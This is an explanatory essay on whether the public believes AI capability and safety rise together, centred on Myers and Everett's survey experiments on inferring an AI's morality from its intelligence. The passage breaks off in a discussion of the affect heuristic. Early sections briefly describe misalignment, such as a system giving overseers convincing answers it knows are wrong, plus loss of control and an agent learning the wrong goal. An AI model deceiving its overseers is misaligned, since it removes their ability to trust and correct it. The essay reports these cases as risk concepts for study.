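# Public beliefs about whether AI capability and safety move together, and the trade-offs people perceive

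## What it means for capability and safety to move together

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, capability means how much a system can do, and safety means how far it avoids causing harm. Some people outside the field expect more capable systems to behave better. Some think developers must accept slower progress or a less useful product to make AI safer, and many people hold both views. These beliefs may matter in practice because voters, officials and managers have a say in how much money, staff and computing power go into making AI safer. Someone who expects safety to improve along with capability has less reason to devote resources to it separately.

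Beliefs about whether AI capability and safety move together are hard to measure, partly because the terms are vague. A person who says they go together may mean that the two tend to increase together, or that greater capability makes AI safer. Safety also covers several properties, which may relate to capability in different ways.

### Capability and the parts of safety

Capability means how well an AI system can carry out tasks or reach goals, whatever the goals are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, similarly defines it as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in given conditions. Neither definition depends on whether the tasks are good, so, other things equal, a system that can write working malicious software is more capable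 than one that cannot.

Safety means how far an AI system avoids causing harm. It depends on how reliably the system avoids accidents, how well it resists misuse, and whether its own aims lead it to cause harm. These three parts follow from Bengio and colleagues, who describe harm through misuse or malfunction and count both unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

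In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinctions and give an example of each. Their example of a reliability failure, which they call a mistake, is an AI system running a power grid that doesn't know a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Their example of misuse is a hacker using an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment, in their terms, is when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and their example is a system that gives its human overseers convincing answers that it "knows" are wrong (they use "know" very broadly). They add a fourth group, structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. These risks are not properties of a system, and the definition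 of safety above excludes them, though survey respondents may well have them in mind.

The split matters because capability affects each part differently, almost by definition. Reliability overlaps with capability because a system that makes fewer mistakes is better at its task, and Shah and colleagues list improving AI capabilities among four remedies for mistakes. The risk of misuse, however, grows with capability. A system that cannot help anyone build a weapon cannot be misused in that way, and Shah and colleagues accept inability as one kind of argument that a system is safe.

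It is harder to say whether greater capability makes a system's aims safer or more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues hold that a severe loss of control would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. An experiment they describe shows, on a small scale, that a capable system can have the wrong aim. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still found its way to the old place, because it had learned the wrong goal.

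Progress on one part of safety may even set back another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. They also think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. A person who says that AI is getting safer could be right about errors but wrong about hackers, and a survey question that uses only the word "safe" won't show which one they had in mind.

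### Correlation, cause and preference

A perceived correlation is a belief that safer AI systems tend to be more capable, that they tend to be less capable, or that the two properties are unrelated. The belief has to be about some set of systems, but people seldom say which. The correlation across all the systems on sale this month could differ from the correlation across one developer's systems over ten years.

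A causal belief goes further and holds that more capability makes AI systems safer or less safe. A correlation alone cannot establish this. Rich developers might hire better people for every job, for example. Their systems would then be both more capable and safer than those of poor developers, even if capability had no effect on safety. In that case, a government that noticed the correlation and subsidised only capability would get no extra safety.

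"I would accept slower progress for more safety" is a preference about what to give up, and it leaves open most of what a person believes about AI. A pollster who infers beliefs from such preferences will therefore misread some respondents. One may think that capability usually brings safety but still want developers to slow down in case this time it doesn't. Another may think that the two conflict sharply but choose speed because she expects large benefits.

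Preferences also depend on whether the question mentions what would be lost. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives an example from January 2003. When asked about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, 68% of respondents were in favour, but only 43% were when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. There may well be a similar gap between support for safe AI and support for safe AI that arrives five years later. Only the question that mentions the loss is about a trade-off, meaning a choice in which more of one good, at a given time and with given resources, means less of another.

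### A laboratory over two years

The words "at a given time and with given resources" matter in that definition, as a made-up example shows. A laboratory has 100 researchers in year one, with 90 working on capability and 10 on safety. In year two it has 200, with 150 on capability and 50 on safety. The last two rows of the table show other ways it could have divided the same 200 people.

| | Capability | Safety | Total |
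|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Year two | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Year two, if safety had stayed at 10 people | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Year two, if safety had stayed at 10% of staff | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Within a year, the total number of capability and safety researchers is fixed, so each researcher who moves to safety leaves capability with one fewer. Between the two years, the total grew by 100, which allowed capability staff to grow by 60 and safety staff by 40. Capability and safety staff can therefore rise together from one year to the next even though they trade off within each year.

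If the laboratory had kept its safety team at 10, it would have had 190 people on capability, so expanding the safety team left it with 40 fewer capability researchers. Somebody who looks only at the first two rows could easily miss this trade-off, because seeing it requires comparing what the laboratory did with something that did not happen. Neither team's growth caused the other's here; both grew because the laboratory did.

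Headcount in this example measures effort, and 50 safety researchers do not guarantee a safer system than 10 did if the dangers have grown faster than the team. Some work, especially on reliability, serves both purposes, so a gain in one may take away less than an equal amount from the other. The laboratory could also keep both teams growing by hiring more people, but that would cost it money.

### The orthogonality thesis

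One part of safety concerns a system's own aims, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's aims can vary independently of its intelligence. Under this claim, which he named the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is close to capability as defined above. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and filling the future with paperclips.

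Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent might soon become so. His view is also compatible with objective moral truths. Even if such truths moved every fully rational agent to act on them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

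The thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but not how common they are. Bostrom notes that although nearly all of them are logically possible, giving a superintelligent system a particular goal, such as respecting human beings, is not necessarily easy in practice. He also thinks people can sometimes predict a system's goals, for instance from what competent designers intended, or from the human brain that a digital mind copies.

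Capability and safety could be correlated in practice even if the orthogonality thesis is true. If developers became better at instilling good aims as they became better at building capable systems, real systems would tend to have both, though other combinations would remain possible. Under different incentives, another combination could be more common. The thesis and the claim that smarter systems have so far behaved better could therefore both be true. Determining whether more capable systems are safer requires evidence about actual systems. The thesis also does not address reliability or misuse by people.

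### Thinking AI powerful and thinking it good

Beliefs about AI may need to be separated in a similar way, and a recent scheme for classifying media coverage offers some support for this. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American discourse about AI along three dimensions: valence (how good or bad a speaker takes AI to be), effectiveness (how weak or powerful) and trajectory (how fast it is improving, spreading and having effects). The narratives she calls Hype and Doom both present AI as powerful and advancing quickly, but differ on whether it is good. Denial combines a negative view of AI with the belief that it works badly and will improve slowly. Normalcy is neutral to positive, and presents AI as moderately effective and slow to change. A single scale from pessimist to optimist would put Doom and Denial side by side, although their adherents disagree about nearly everything AI can do.

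This supports treating "powerful" and "good" as separate concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about the public. Morris analyses media narratives and presents no survey data, so her scheme cannot show whether ordinary people who think AI is powerful also tend to think it is good. "Good" is also broader than "safe", since valence includes job losses, environmental costs and attitudes to capitalism. Morris puts any motives of the AI itself under valence but counts reliability as part of effectiveness. Using valence to measure safety would therefore leave out reliability, which is a third of what safety means here.

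Researchers can measure such beliefs separately and then test whether they go together. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people see 14 kinds of AI, ratings of a system's agency (roughly, its ability to think and act) rose with ratings of its moral agency, though less steeply than for entities other than AI. A system can have moral agency, the ability to do right or wrong, without being disposed to do right, but some experiments have found that people also expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

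### Polls and survey experiments

An ordinary poll asks a sample of people the same questions and describes their answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide for political scientists, defines a survey experiment as a study in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of the questionnaire. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers reflect the versions, plus some random noise.

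Pew Research Center used this design in January 2002, when it asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy. Domestic policy was chosen by 52% and foreign policy by 34%. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, only 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. Either result alone would have looked like a straightforward measure of the public's priorities.

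A poll can show what share of people think a given AI system is safe. An experimenter could describe that system to everyone, tell half of them that it does unusually well on difficult tests, and then ask them all how safe they think it is. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much news about capability changes beliefs about safety. Such an effect on respondents' judgement would not be evidence that capability makes real systems safer.

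In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary many features at once to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. In one that EGAP describes, respondents compared pairs of fictional immigrants whose nine attributes, such as education and country of origin, varied at random. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, by having them compare AI policies that vary in features such as accident risk, delay and cost.

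Random assignment does not fix a badly designed question, and beliefs about capability and safety are hard to ask about. Pew Research Center warns that some respondents, especially less informed ones, tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Somebody who agrees both that smarter AI will be safer and that safety work slows AI down may hold the consistent view that the laboratory example allows, or may just tend to agree with statements. Pew's usual remedy is to make respondents choose between two statements. But YouGov, a polling company, found in a survey experiment on views about Covid-19 that such choices can produce highly variable results when the statements do not exclude each other, because the same person may find both appealing and a small change of wording can lead many people to switch answers. "They rise together" and "they trade off" do not exclude each other either. Two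 separate questions, each specifying whether it means change over time or a choice at one moment, would avoid this problem but make the survey longer.

Even a well-designed survey experiment measures only how people answer a questionnaire. EGAP cites work by Boas and colleagues, who ran survey and field experiments in the same setting and found that information about corruption affected support for incumbent politicians very differently in the two types of experiment. Support for making sacrifices for AI safety could also change once the sacrifices are real.

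## Whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral

Survey experiments suggest that people do expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral, although they do not reliably expect it to be less dangerous. The most direct evidence comes from Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. They ran nine studies in which British adults read how intelligent an AI was and then said how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be. Myers and Everett give the total as 3,895 participants, though the samples they list add up to 3,913. They also pre-registered the studies, which means that they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance. (One line of their supplement makes an exception of Study 1a, but the supplement also links to a registration for it.)

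### Separate groups and sudden breakthroughs

In four of the nine studies, Myers and Everett compared separate groups. Each of the 695 people in Study 1a read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent "extremely high in intelligence" on many tests, and others read that experts had rated it very low. They had to assume that these ratings were "entirely correct" and say what they expected the agent to be like, given its intelligence. Other groups read similar reports about the agent's morality.

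Each participant in this design sees only one version, so participants cannot easily tell which comparison the researchers care about. But someone who reads that OmegaAI is brilliant may assume that it has a rich and careful developer, and expect it to be more moral for that reason. That person would believe that intelligence and morality are correlated in AIs, without necessarily believing that intelligence makes an AI more moral.

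Four other studies used a before-and-after design. In Study 1b, 739 people rated an agent with very low intelligence or very low morality, read about a breakthrough, and then rated the same agent again. For OmegaAI, the breakthrough was in machine learning. Tom took a pill that would "rapidly and drastically increase a person's intelligence" and became "intelligent at a super-human level". Since the story changes only the agent's intelligence, a higher morality rating the second time suggests that participants thought the added intelligence had made the agent more moral. However, people who answer the same question before and after one piece of news may guess which way their answer is expected to move.

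In the ninth study, Study 3, Myers and Everett asked people outright how much the breakthrough had changed each trait.

### How far the morality ratings rose

Participants in Study 1a answered the question "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?" on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"). They rated the unintelligent OmegaAI 2.55 on average and the highly intelligent one 3.49. The corresponding averages for Tom were 4.25 and 4.85.

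Myers and Everett report a partial eta squared of 0.11 for the effect of intelligence, with Tom and OmegaAI combined, so the level of intelligence in the story accounted for 11% of the variation in morality ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. Whether the agent was a man or an AI had a larger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.33.

They report most of their other results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. OmegaAI's two averages are 0.94 points apart and the standard deviation within each group was about 1.24, so d is 0.76. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the before-and-after studies, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so d values from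 the two designs are not strictly comparable.

In Study 1b, OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 after the breakthrough in its intelligence (d = 0.78). Tom's rating rose only from 3.99 to 4.22 (d = 0.17).

The four pilot studies, which had no human agent, point the same way with smaller effects:

- In Pilot A (331 people), participants read that experts expected AI either to outdo the most intelligent human or never to match human intelligence. Those who read the first version expected future AI to be more moral (d = 0.48).
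- In Pilot B (374 people), OmegaAI either identified a promising vaccine or talked nonsense about one. The effect was 0.63, but the successful AI had also done something good for the world, and participants may have judged it by that.
- In Pilot C (362 people), OmegaAI began as comparable to systems like ChatGPT and then became "super intelligent". Its morality rating rose by a quarter of a point, from 3.22 to 3.46 (d = 0.22).
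- Pilot D (332 people) told a similar story about an autonomous agent that began no better than current systems, and sometimes worse (d = 0.38).

Pilot C starts from the kind of AI that people know, and it produced the smallest effect. The larger effects in the main studies come from comparisons with an AI of very low intelligence, which people don't have in mind when they read about a new model. Real news about AI progress may therefore have an effect closer to Pilot C's.

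Participants expected intelligence to improve an AI's morality, but they still rated a highly intelligent AI as less moral than the average person. On a second scale, from −3 (much less moral than the average person) to 3 (much more moral), the highly intelligent OmegaAI averaged −0.76 in Study 1a and −0.54 in Study 1b.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A higher rating for "morality" could mean that people think a more intelligent AI better understands what others count as right and wrong (moral competence), or that they think it cares more about acting well (moral motivation). Myers and Everett make the comparison with a psychopath, who may know what other people will condemn and feel no reluctance to do it. It seems reasonable to expect an intelligent system to be good at predicting and explaining moral judgements. Expecting it to care about acting well assumes much more,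 and the orthogonality thesis does not support that assumption.

In Studies 2a, 2b and 3, Myers and Everett asked three questions about competence and three about motivation. The competence questions covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Myers and Everett also narrowed the meaning of intelligence by asking participants to think only of an agent that "can more competently, creatively and effectively achieve its goals", whatever those goals were.

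Study 2a compared separate groups (353 people), and Study 2b used a before-and-after story (362 people). Study 3 (365 people) used a story similar to the one in Study 2b, but participants rated the change in each trait on a slider from −50 ("Drastically reduced") to 50 ("Drastically increased").

| | OmegaAI, competence | OmegaAI, motivation | Tom, competence | Tom, motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
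| Study 2a (low → high intelligence) | 2.08 → 4.01 | 2.77 → 4.03 | 3.05 → 5.64 | 3.79 → 4.65 |
| Study 2b (before → after) | 2.22 → 4.73 | 2.76 → 4.51 | 3.22 → 5.63 | 3.94 → 4.78 |
| Study 3 (expected change) | +19.5 | +14.2 | +19.2 | +11.8 |

In every case, people expected both competence and moral motivation to rise, but competence to rise more. In Study 3, the expected rise for OmegaAI had a d of 1.25 for competence and 0.92 for motivation, where d is the average answer divided by the standard deviation (19.45 divided by 15.58 for competence). If the answers followed a bell curve, which slider answers often don't, a d of 0.92 would mean that about four in five people expected some increase in moral motivation.

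Study 3 is the clearest evidence that people believe intelligence causes morality, because participants could have left the slider at zero ("Remain the same") and on average did not. However, the phrase "as a result of this new breakthrough" in the question encourages a causal answer, so the study would prove little alone. It is fairly convincing together with Study 2a, where nobody read about a change.

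Myers and Everett stress that the inference was sometimes stronger for AI than for humans. This is surprising because humans depend on cooperation, so ignoring morality would often be unintelligent for them, and no such reason applies to AI in general. In Study 2b, ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.75 points for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) and by 0.84 for Tom (d = 0.56). But the evidence for this difference is weak. In Study 2a the two effects were almost identical (0.89 and 0.88), and in Study 3 the gap between 14.2 and 11.8 was not statistically significant. OmegaAI also started with lower ratings than Tom, which left more room for an increase, and even in Study 2b its final rating was slightly below his.

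The motivation questions may also have partly measured beliefs about competence. The fairness question described being fair partly as being "unbiased and impartial", and a participant might expect that from an accurate machine without supposing that it cares about anyone. The question about helping others has a similar problem. Participants read that OmegaAI had become better at achieving its goals, but not what those goals were, so anyone who pictured a product made to assist its users could reasonably conclude that it would now help them more. Reporting each question's results separately in the main text would have made it easier to judge how much of the rise came from harm avoidance, which seems least open to this objection.

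Inferring motivation from intelligence is not clearly a mistake either. Myers and Everett acknowledge that some philosophers, including Nagel and Shafer-Landau, have argued that awareness of a moral reason is enough to motivate a rational agent. They call the inference a "moral illusion" because it goes further than anyone can currently justify. They say their results on what people believe would stand whichever philosophers are right.

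### Trust rose, but danger did not reliably fall

Ratings of danger did not always fall when ratings of intelligence rose, so people did not simply think that smarter AI was safer. The table gives the averages for AI in all nine studies, with the less intelligent version first. For Studies 2a, 2b and 3, the morality column shows moral motivation.

| | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
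| Pilot A | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |
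| Study 3 (expected change) | +14.2 | +18.1 | +12.8 |

Perceived danger rose clearly in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, and did not change significantly in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. It fell a little in Pilot B and Study 2b, but the evidence for both decreases is weak. Myers and Everett report Bayes factors of about 1, which means the data are about as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

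The effect on trust was more consistent. Myers and Everett write that higher intelligence increased trustworthiness in all their studies, but their supplement reports a slight decrease in Pilot C (d = 0.16). Trustworthiness rose in the other eight studies, often by a large amount.

Study 3 has the clearest case of people expecting trustworthiness and danger to rise together. On average, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46), though some may have expected more of one and others more of the other. Answers on danger varied especially widely, with a standard deviation more than twice the mean, so a good many participants must have expected OmegaAI to become less dangerous or stay the same.

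Myers and Everett think that intelligence can raise perceived danger by making an AI more able to do harm, but can also lower it because people take intelligence as a sign of better intentions. Some of the answers in Study 3 fit this account. Among participants who expected the same change in moral competence, those who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. At a given level of motivation, more competence went with slightly less trust, perhaps because people are wary of an agent that knows more about morality without caring more about it. However, these expectations were not randomly assigned, and people who feel warmly towards AI might rate it highly on both motivation and trust for that reason alone.

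Myers and Everett also asked only how "dangerous" OmegaAI would be, which covers mistakes and misuse as well as bad intentions. It would not be paradoxical for a participant to rate a more intelligent OmegaAI as both more moral and more dangerous, because she could think it would mean well and still worry about who might control it.

Fear of mistakes might explain some of the variation between studies. The very unintelligent OmegaAI of Studies 1a to 2b scored between 4.4 and 4.7 for danger, while the more ordinary AI at the start of Pilots C and D scored about 4. If people expect a stupid AI to blunder, making it more intelligent would reduce that danger while adding another. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and it can't explain all of the variation, because the intelligent AI also scored higher in Pilots A, C and D than in the main studies.

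The form of the question also seems to affect people's answers. Studies 2b and 3 used much the same story of a sudden leap in intelligence. When participants rated danger before and after the leap, the average rating fell slightly, but when they rated the change directly, they reported an increase on average. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could conclude that the public thinks smarter AI is less dangerous or more dangerous, depending on which one they asked.

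Greater intelligence never made Tom seem less dangerous. Myers and Everett report in their main text that it did in Study 1a, but the averages in their supplement rise from 3.18 to 3.40, which is not a significant difference. In Studies 1b, 2a, 2b and 3, the more intelligent Tom seemed significantly more dangerous. He also gained much less trust than OmegaAI. In Study 3, the expected rise was 3.6 for Tom and 18.1 for OmegaAI.

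### Whether a halo effect explains it

The halo effect, the tendency to let one good trait raise one's judgement of unrelated traits, could by itself produce most of the results on morality and trust. Participants would learn that OmegaAI is highly intelligent, form a good overall impression of it, and then rate it higher on whatever traits they are asked about next.

Myers and Everett argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, and their results on danger are the best evidence for that. If participants were only forming a general good impression of a more intelligent OmegaAI, they should also have rated it less dangerous, but in four studies they rated it more dangerous. When OmegaAI was described as more moral instead, danger ratings fell in Studies 1a and 1b (from 5.39 to 4.11 in Study 1b).

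They also point out that intelligence raised participants' expectations of moral competence more than of moral motivation, whereas a pure halo effect should raise both about equally. This shows that participants were reasoning about what intelligence is good for. It doesn't rule out that they inferred competence by reasoning while a halo effect raised their expectations of motivation. Even a partial halo effect would matter a good deal, because motivation is the hardest part of the inference to justify.

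They also argue that morality affected perceived intelligence more than intelligence affected perceived morality, which a simple halo effect would not predict. This argument is less convincing for AI. In Study 1b, the pattern held for Tom but not for OmegaAI, whose intelligence rating rose by 0.99 after the breakthrough in its morality and whose morality rating rose by 1.11 after the breakthrough in its intelligence. Pilot D fits the claim for AI very well, with rises of 1.58 in perceived intelligence and 0.44 in perceived morality, but Pilot C found no significant difference on the main scale.

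People might instead be applying to machines what they believe about each other. Myers and Everett cite Stellar and Willer (2018), who found that people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. Or participants might assume that developers build AI for a purpose and would make sure it behaves well. Myers and Everett doubt this second explanation because their stories mention only a breakthrough in intelligence. But participants could still assume that the developers had done other work, and none of the nine studies told them that the developers had done nothing about safety. A study that did would be a useful test, because if participants then stopped expecting the more intelligent AI to be more moral, their expectation would have come from trust in the developers rather than from the AI's intelligence.

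### Whether a stupid AI can be moral at all

The low end of the morality scale, where 1 means "Not at all" moral, is hard to interpret. When participants gave the unintelligent OmegaAI about 2.5, they may have thought that it was immoral, or that it was not the sort of thing that could be moral or immoral.

If they meant the latter, people would see an intelligent OmegaAI as something morality applies to rather than a mere device, and the central result, a rise from 2.5 to 3.5, would be little evidence of whether they expect it to be good. Tom's scores fit this reading. Few people doubt that a man of low intelligence can be moral, and the less intelligent Tom scored around 4, near the middle of the scale. Intelligence also changed his rating less. The trust ratings fit too. In Study 1a, the low-morality Tom scored 2.15 for trustworthiness and the low-morality OmegaAI scored 3.1. Myers and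 Everett suggest that people may see such a man as malicious but such an AI as unable to grasp moral principles.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) used a scale that avoids some of this. Participants rated the moral character of chatbots from 0 ("very immoral") to 100 ("very moral"), so someone who thought a chatbot was neither could choose the middle. A rise from 20 to 40 would mean that people saw chatbots as less immoral, and a rise from 50 to 70 would mean that their view went from neutral to moral, but the two could look the same on Myers and Everett's scale.

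Some evidence suggests that people regard present AI as lacking motives of any kind. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on survey data, people more readily credited language models with a capacity for cooperation than with faculties related to values, motivation and goals. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, the study of 14 kinds of AI, the association between seeing an entity as able to have experiences such as feelings and seeing it as a moral agent was stronger for AIs than for other entities. Participants who read about a superintelligent OmegaAI may have imagined that it also had feelings, which could explain why they thought it would care.

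The separate questions on motivation only partly solve the problem, because an AI with no motives at all would also score low on "motivated to help others". Still, participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI level with the average person on moral motivation in Study 2a, and slightly above in Study 2b. At least some of them must have thought it had real concern for people, or something they were willing to call concern.

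### Beyond British survey volunteers

All nine samples were UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Knowing more about AI made little difference to their morality ratings, so people who have used chatbots probably make the inference too. But the knowledge test was easy, and most participants in Study 2b answered every question correctly, so the results don't show what experts would say.

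Myers and Everett published their paper in June 2026, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments yet. Related studies give mixed support. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants judged computer-generated faces of AI managers that looked more or less competent. The two versions differed significantly in warmth for male faces, but not for female or neutral ones. This suggests that people don't automatically link competence with good character, but it is only a partial counter-example, because warmth is not the same as morality and a competent-looking face is a much weaker cue than an expert's report.

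Myers and Everett cite a contrary finding by Koverola and colleagues (2022) that people associated superhuman cognitive ability with immorality when humans had gained it through brain technology. Tom's pill might have raised similar doubts, which could be why his morality rating barely moved in Study 1b. But in Study 2b he had a similar jump in intelligence, and his moral motivation rating rose by 0.84 points, almost exactly the difference between the intelligent and unintelligent versions of Tom in Study 2a.

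Some people may expect good conduct from AI for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Participants in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) were more willing to have an AI check compliance with moral standards than make moral decisions (average preferences for AI of 46.9 and 34.5). In explaining their answers, they cited AI's lack of ulterior motives significantly more often for compliance than for decisions. An unintelligent AI also has no ulterior motives, so this belief could raise the ratings of every AI but would not explain why the intelligent one scored higher.

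People also seem to doubt that AI will ever be morally better than humans. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Yet the same participants had rated an AI's moral reasoning above that of humans on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. People's general views of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they judge a particular piece of its work.

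It is unknown whether people in other countries infer morality from intelligence as strongly, but fear of AI varies a good deal between countries. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, found that people fear AI in a job when the psychological traits they think the job needs don't match those they think AI has. *Fears about artificial intelligence*, a summary of that research on HealthManagement.org, lists India, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the more fearful countries and Japan, China and Turkey among the less fearful. The results on danger might well be different in Japan, even if those on morality were not.

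Participants were also told about either OmegaAI's intelligence or its morality, never both, because Myers and Everett varied the two separately. People who use a real system see how it behaves and read about what it has done, and that evidence could easily outweigh a guess about its morality based on its intelligence.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a research review, separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals. Myers and Everett's single question about trustworthiness could have measured either. Rating a machine as trustworthy is also different from relying on it. In a cross-cultural study described in the review, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their minds about as much after advice from either.

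## Why people expect good outcomes to come together

The participants in Myers and Everett's studies knew almost nothing about OmegaAI but still rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous it would be, so they must have relied on beliefs they already had. The halo effect is one way they could have done this. Research on how people judge economies, hazards and exam performance suggests three others. People may assume that good things promote each other, judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it, or take success at one task as a sign of general ability.

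### Answering without knowing the cause

The good-begets-good heuristic is the assumption that a rise in one good variable raises other good variables and lowers bad ones. Leiser and Aroch (2009), in *Lay understanding of macroeconomic causation*, found it in people's answers to questions of the form "If variable A increases, how will this affect variable B?" They asked people with and without training in economics about all combinations of 19 economic indicators. The untrained participants rated their understanding of the concepts as medium to low but were still willing to answer most of the questions.

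Suppose someone using the heuristic scores each indicator +1 if she thinks it is good and −1 if she thinks it is bad. She then multiplies two indicators' scores to predict how a rise in one affects the other. Corporate profits (+1) and inflation (−1) give −1, so she expects higher profits to lower inflation. Taxes (−1) and inflation (−1) give +1, so she expects higher taxes to raise inflation. She needs only 19 scores to answer all 342 questions without thinking about how one indicator causes another to change.

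Some of the rule's answers will be wrong. In textbook economics, higher taxes reduce spending and so, other things equal, lower inflation. The rule also makes every effect run equally in both directions, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, even though some effects run only one way, as when rain wets the street. Leiser and Aroch conclude that the heuristic makes people feel competent without understanding the mechanism.

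There is some support for the heuristic outside their study. Dixon, Griffiths and Lim (2014), in *Lay people's models of the economy*, examined Australian consumers' expectations about economic conditions, unemployment and prices. They tested whether the answers fitted the heuristic, whether they were rational, and whether they matched how Australian economic policy worked, and they report some support for these hypotheses. Answers that fit all three can't show that people relied on the heuristic rather than on knowledge of the economy.

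To apply the heuristic to AI, people need only a view on whether capability is good. Someone who thinks it is, and naturally thinks safety is good too, will expect more capable systems to be safer. Someone who thinks capability is bad, perhaps because she associates it with losing her job, will expect more capable systems to be less safe. The heuristic could therefore produce both optimists and pessimists. It doesn't explain Myers and Everett's Study 3 as easily. Participants in that study on average expected a leap in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more moral and more dangerous, but the heuristic predicts only one of those changes, depending on whether people see intelligence as good or bad.

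Applying this heuristic to AI is an inference, since nobody appears to have asked people Leiser and Aroch's kind of question about AI. Researchers could test it cheaply by asking one group whether capability, safety, low prices and early release are good things, asking another group how each affects the others, and checking whether the first group's opinions predict the second group's answers. Early release and safety would be the most important pair to examine. If people think both are good, the heuristic predicts that they expect earlier release to make AI safer, although poll majorities for slower development suggest that many may not expect this.

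### Judging risk and benefit from one feeling

The affect heuristic is a similar shortcut, but it starts from a feeling about one thing. Someone who likes nuclear power judges its benefits to be high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it does the opposite. In the same way, a positive feeling about AI would make it seem both more useful and safer.

The idea grew out of a 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic, which linked people's judgements of risk and benefit to whether they liked the activity. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, pointed out that people asked about risk might instead deliberately subtract the benefit and report a "net riskiness", which would also explain why the two ratings move in opposite directions.

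To separate these explanations, they asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and solar power. Some of the students had to answer within 5.2 seconds. Time pressure leaves less room for deliberate subtraction, so it should have weakened the inverse relation if subtraction were the cause, and strengthened it if feelings were.

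The negative correlation between students' ratings of risk and benefit was a little stronger under time pressure. A correlation runs from −1 (one rating always falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no such relation) to 1. Within one student's ratings, it averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. It was negative for 27 of the 28 students under pressure and for 22 of the other 26. The difference between the two averages only just approached statistical significance. The two groups also worked at similar speeds, with the hurried students spending about four and a half seconds on each risk rating and the others about five and a half.

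Time pressure made more difference to the correlations between perceived risk and benefit across students for a single item. These averaged −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, hurried students who saw more benefit tended to see less risk (−0.71), while the two were almost unrelated among unhurried students (0.07). Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single items are very uncertain.

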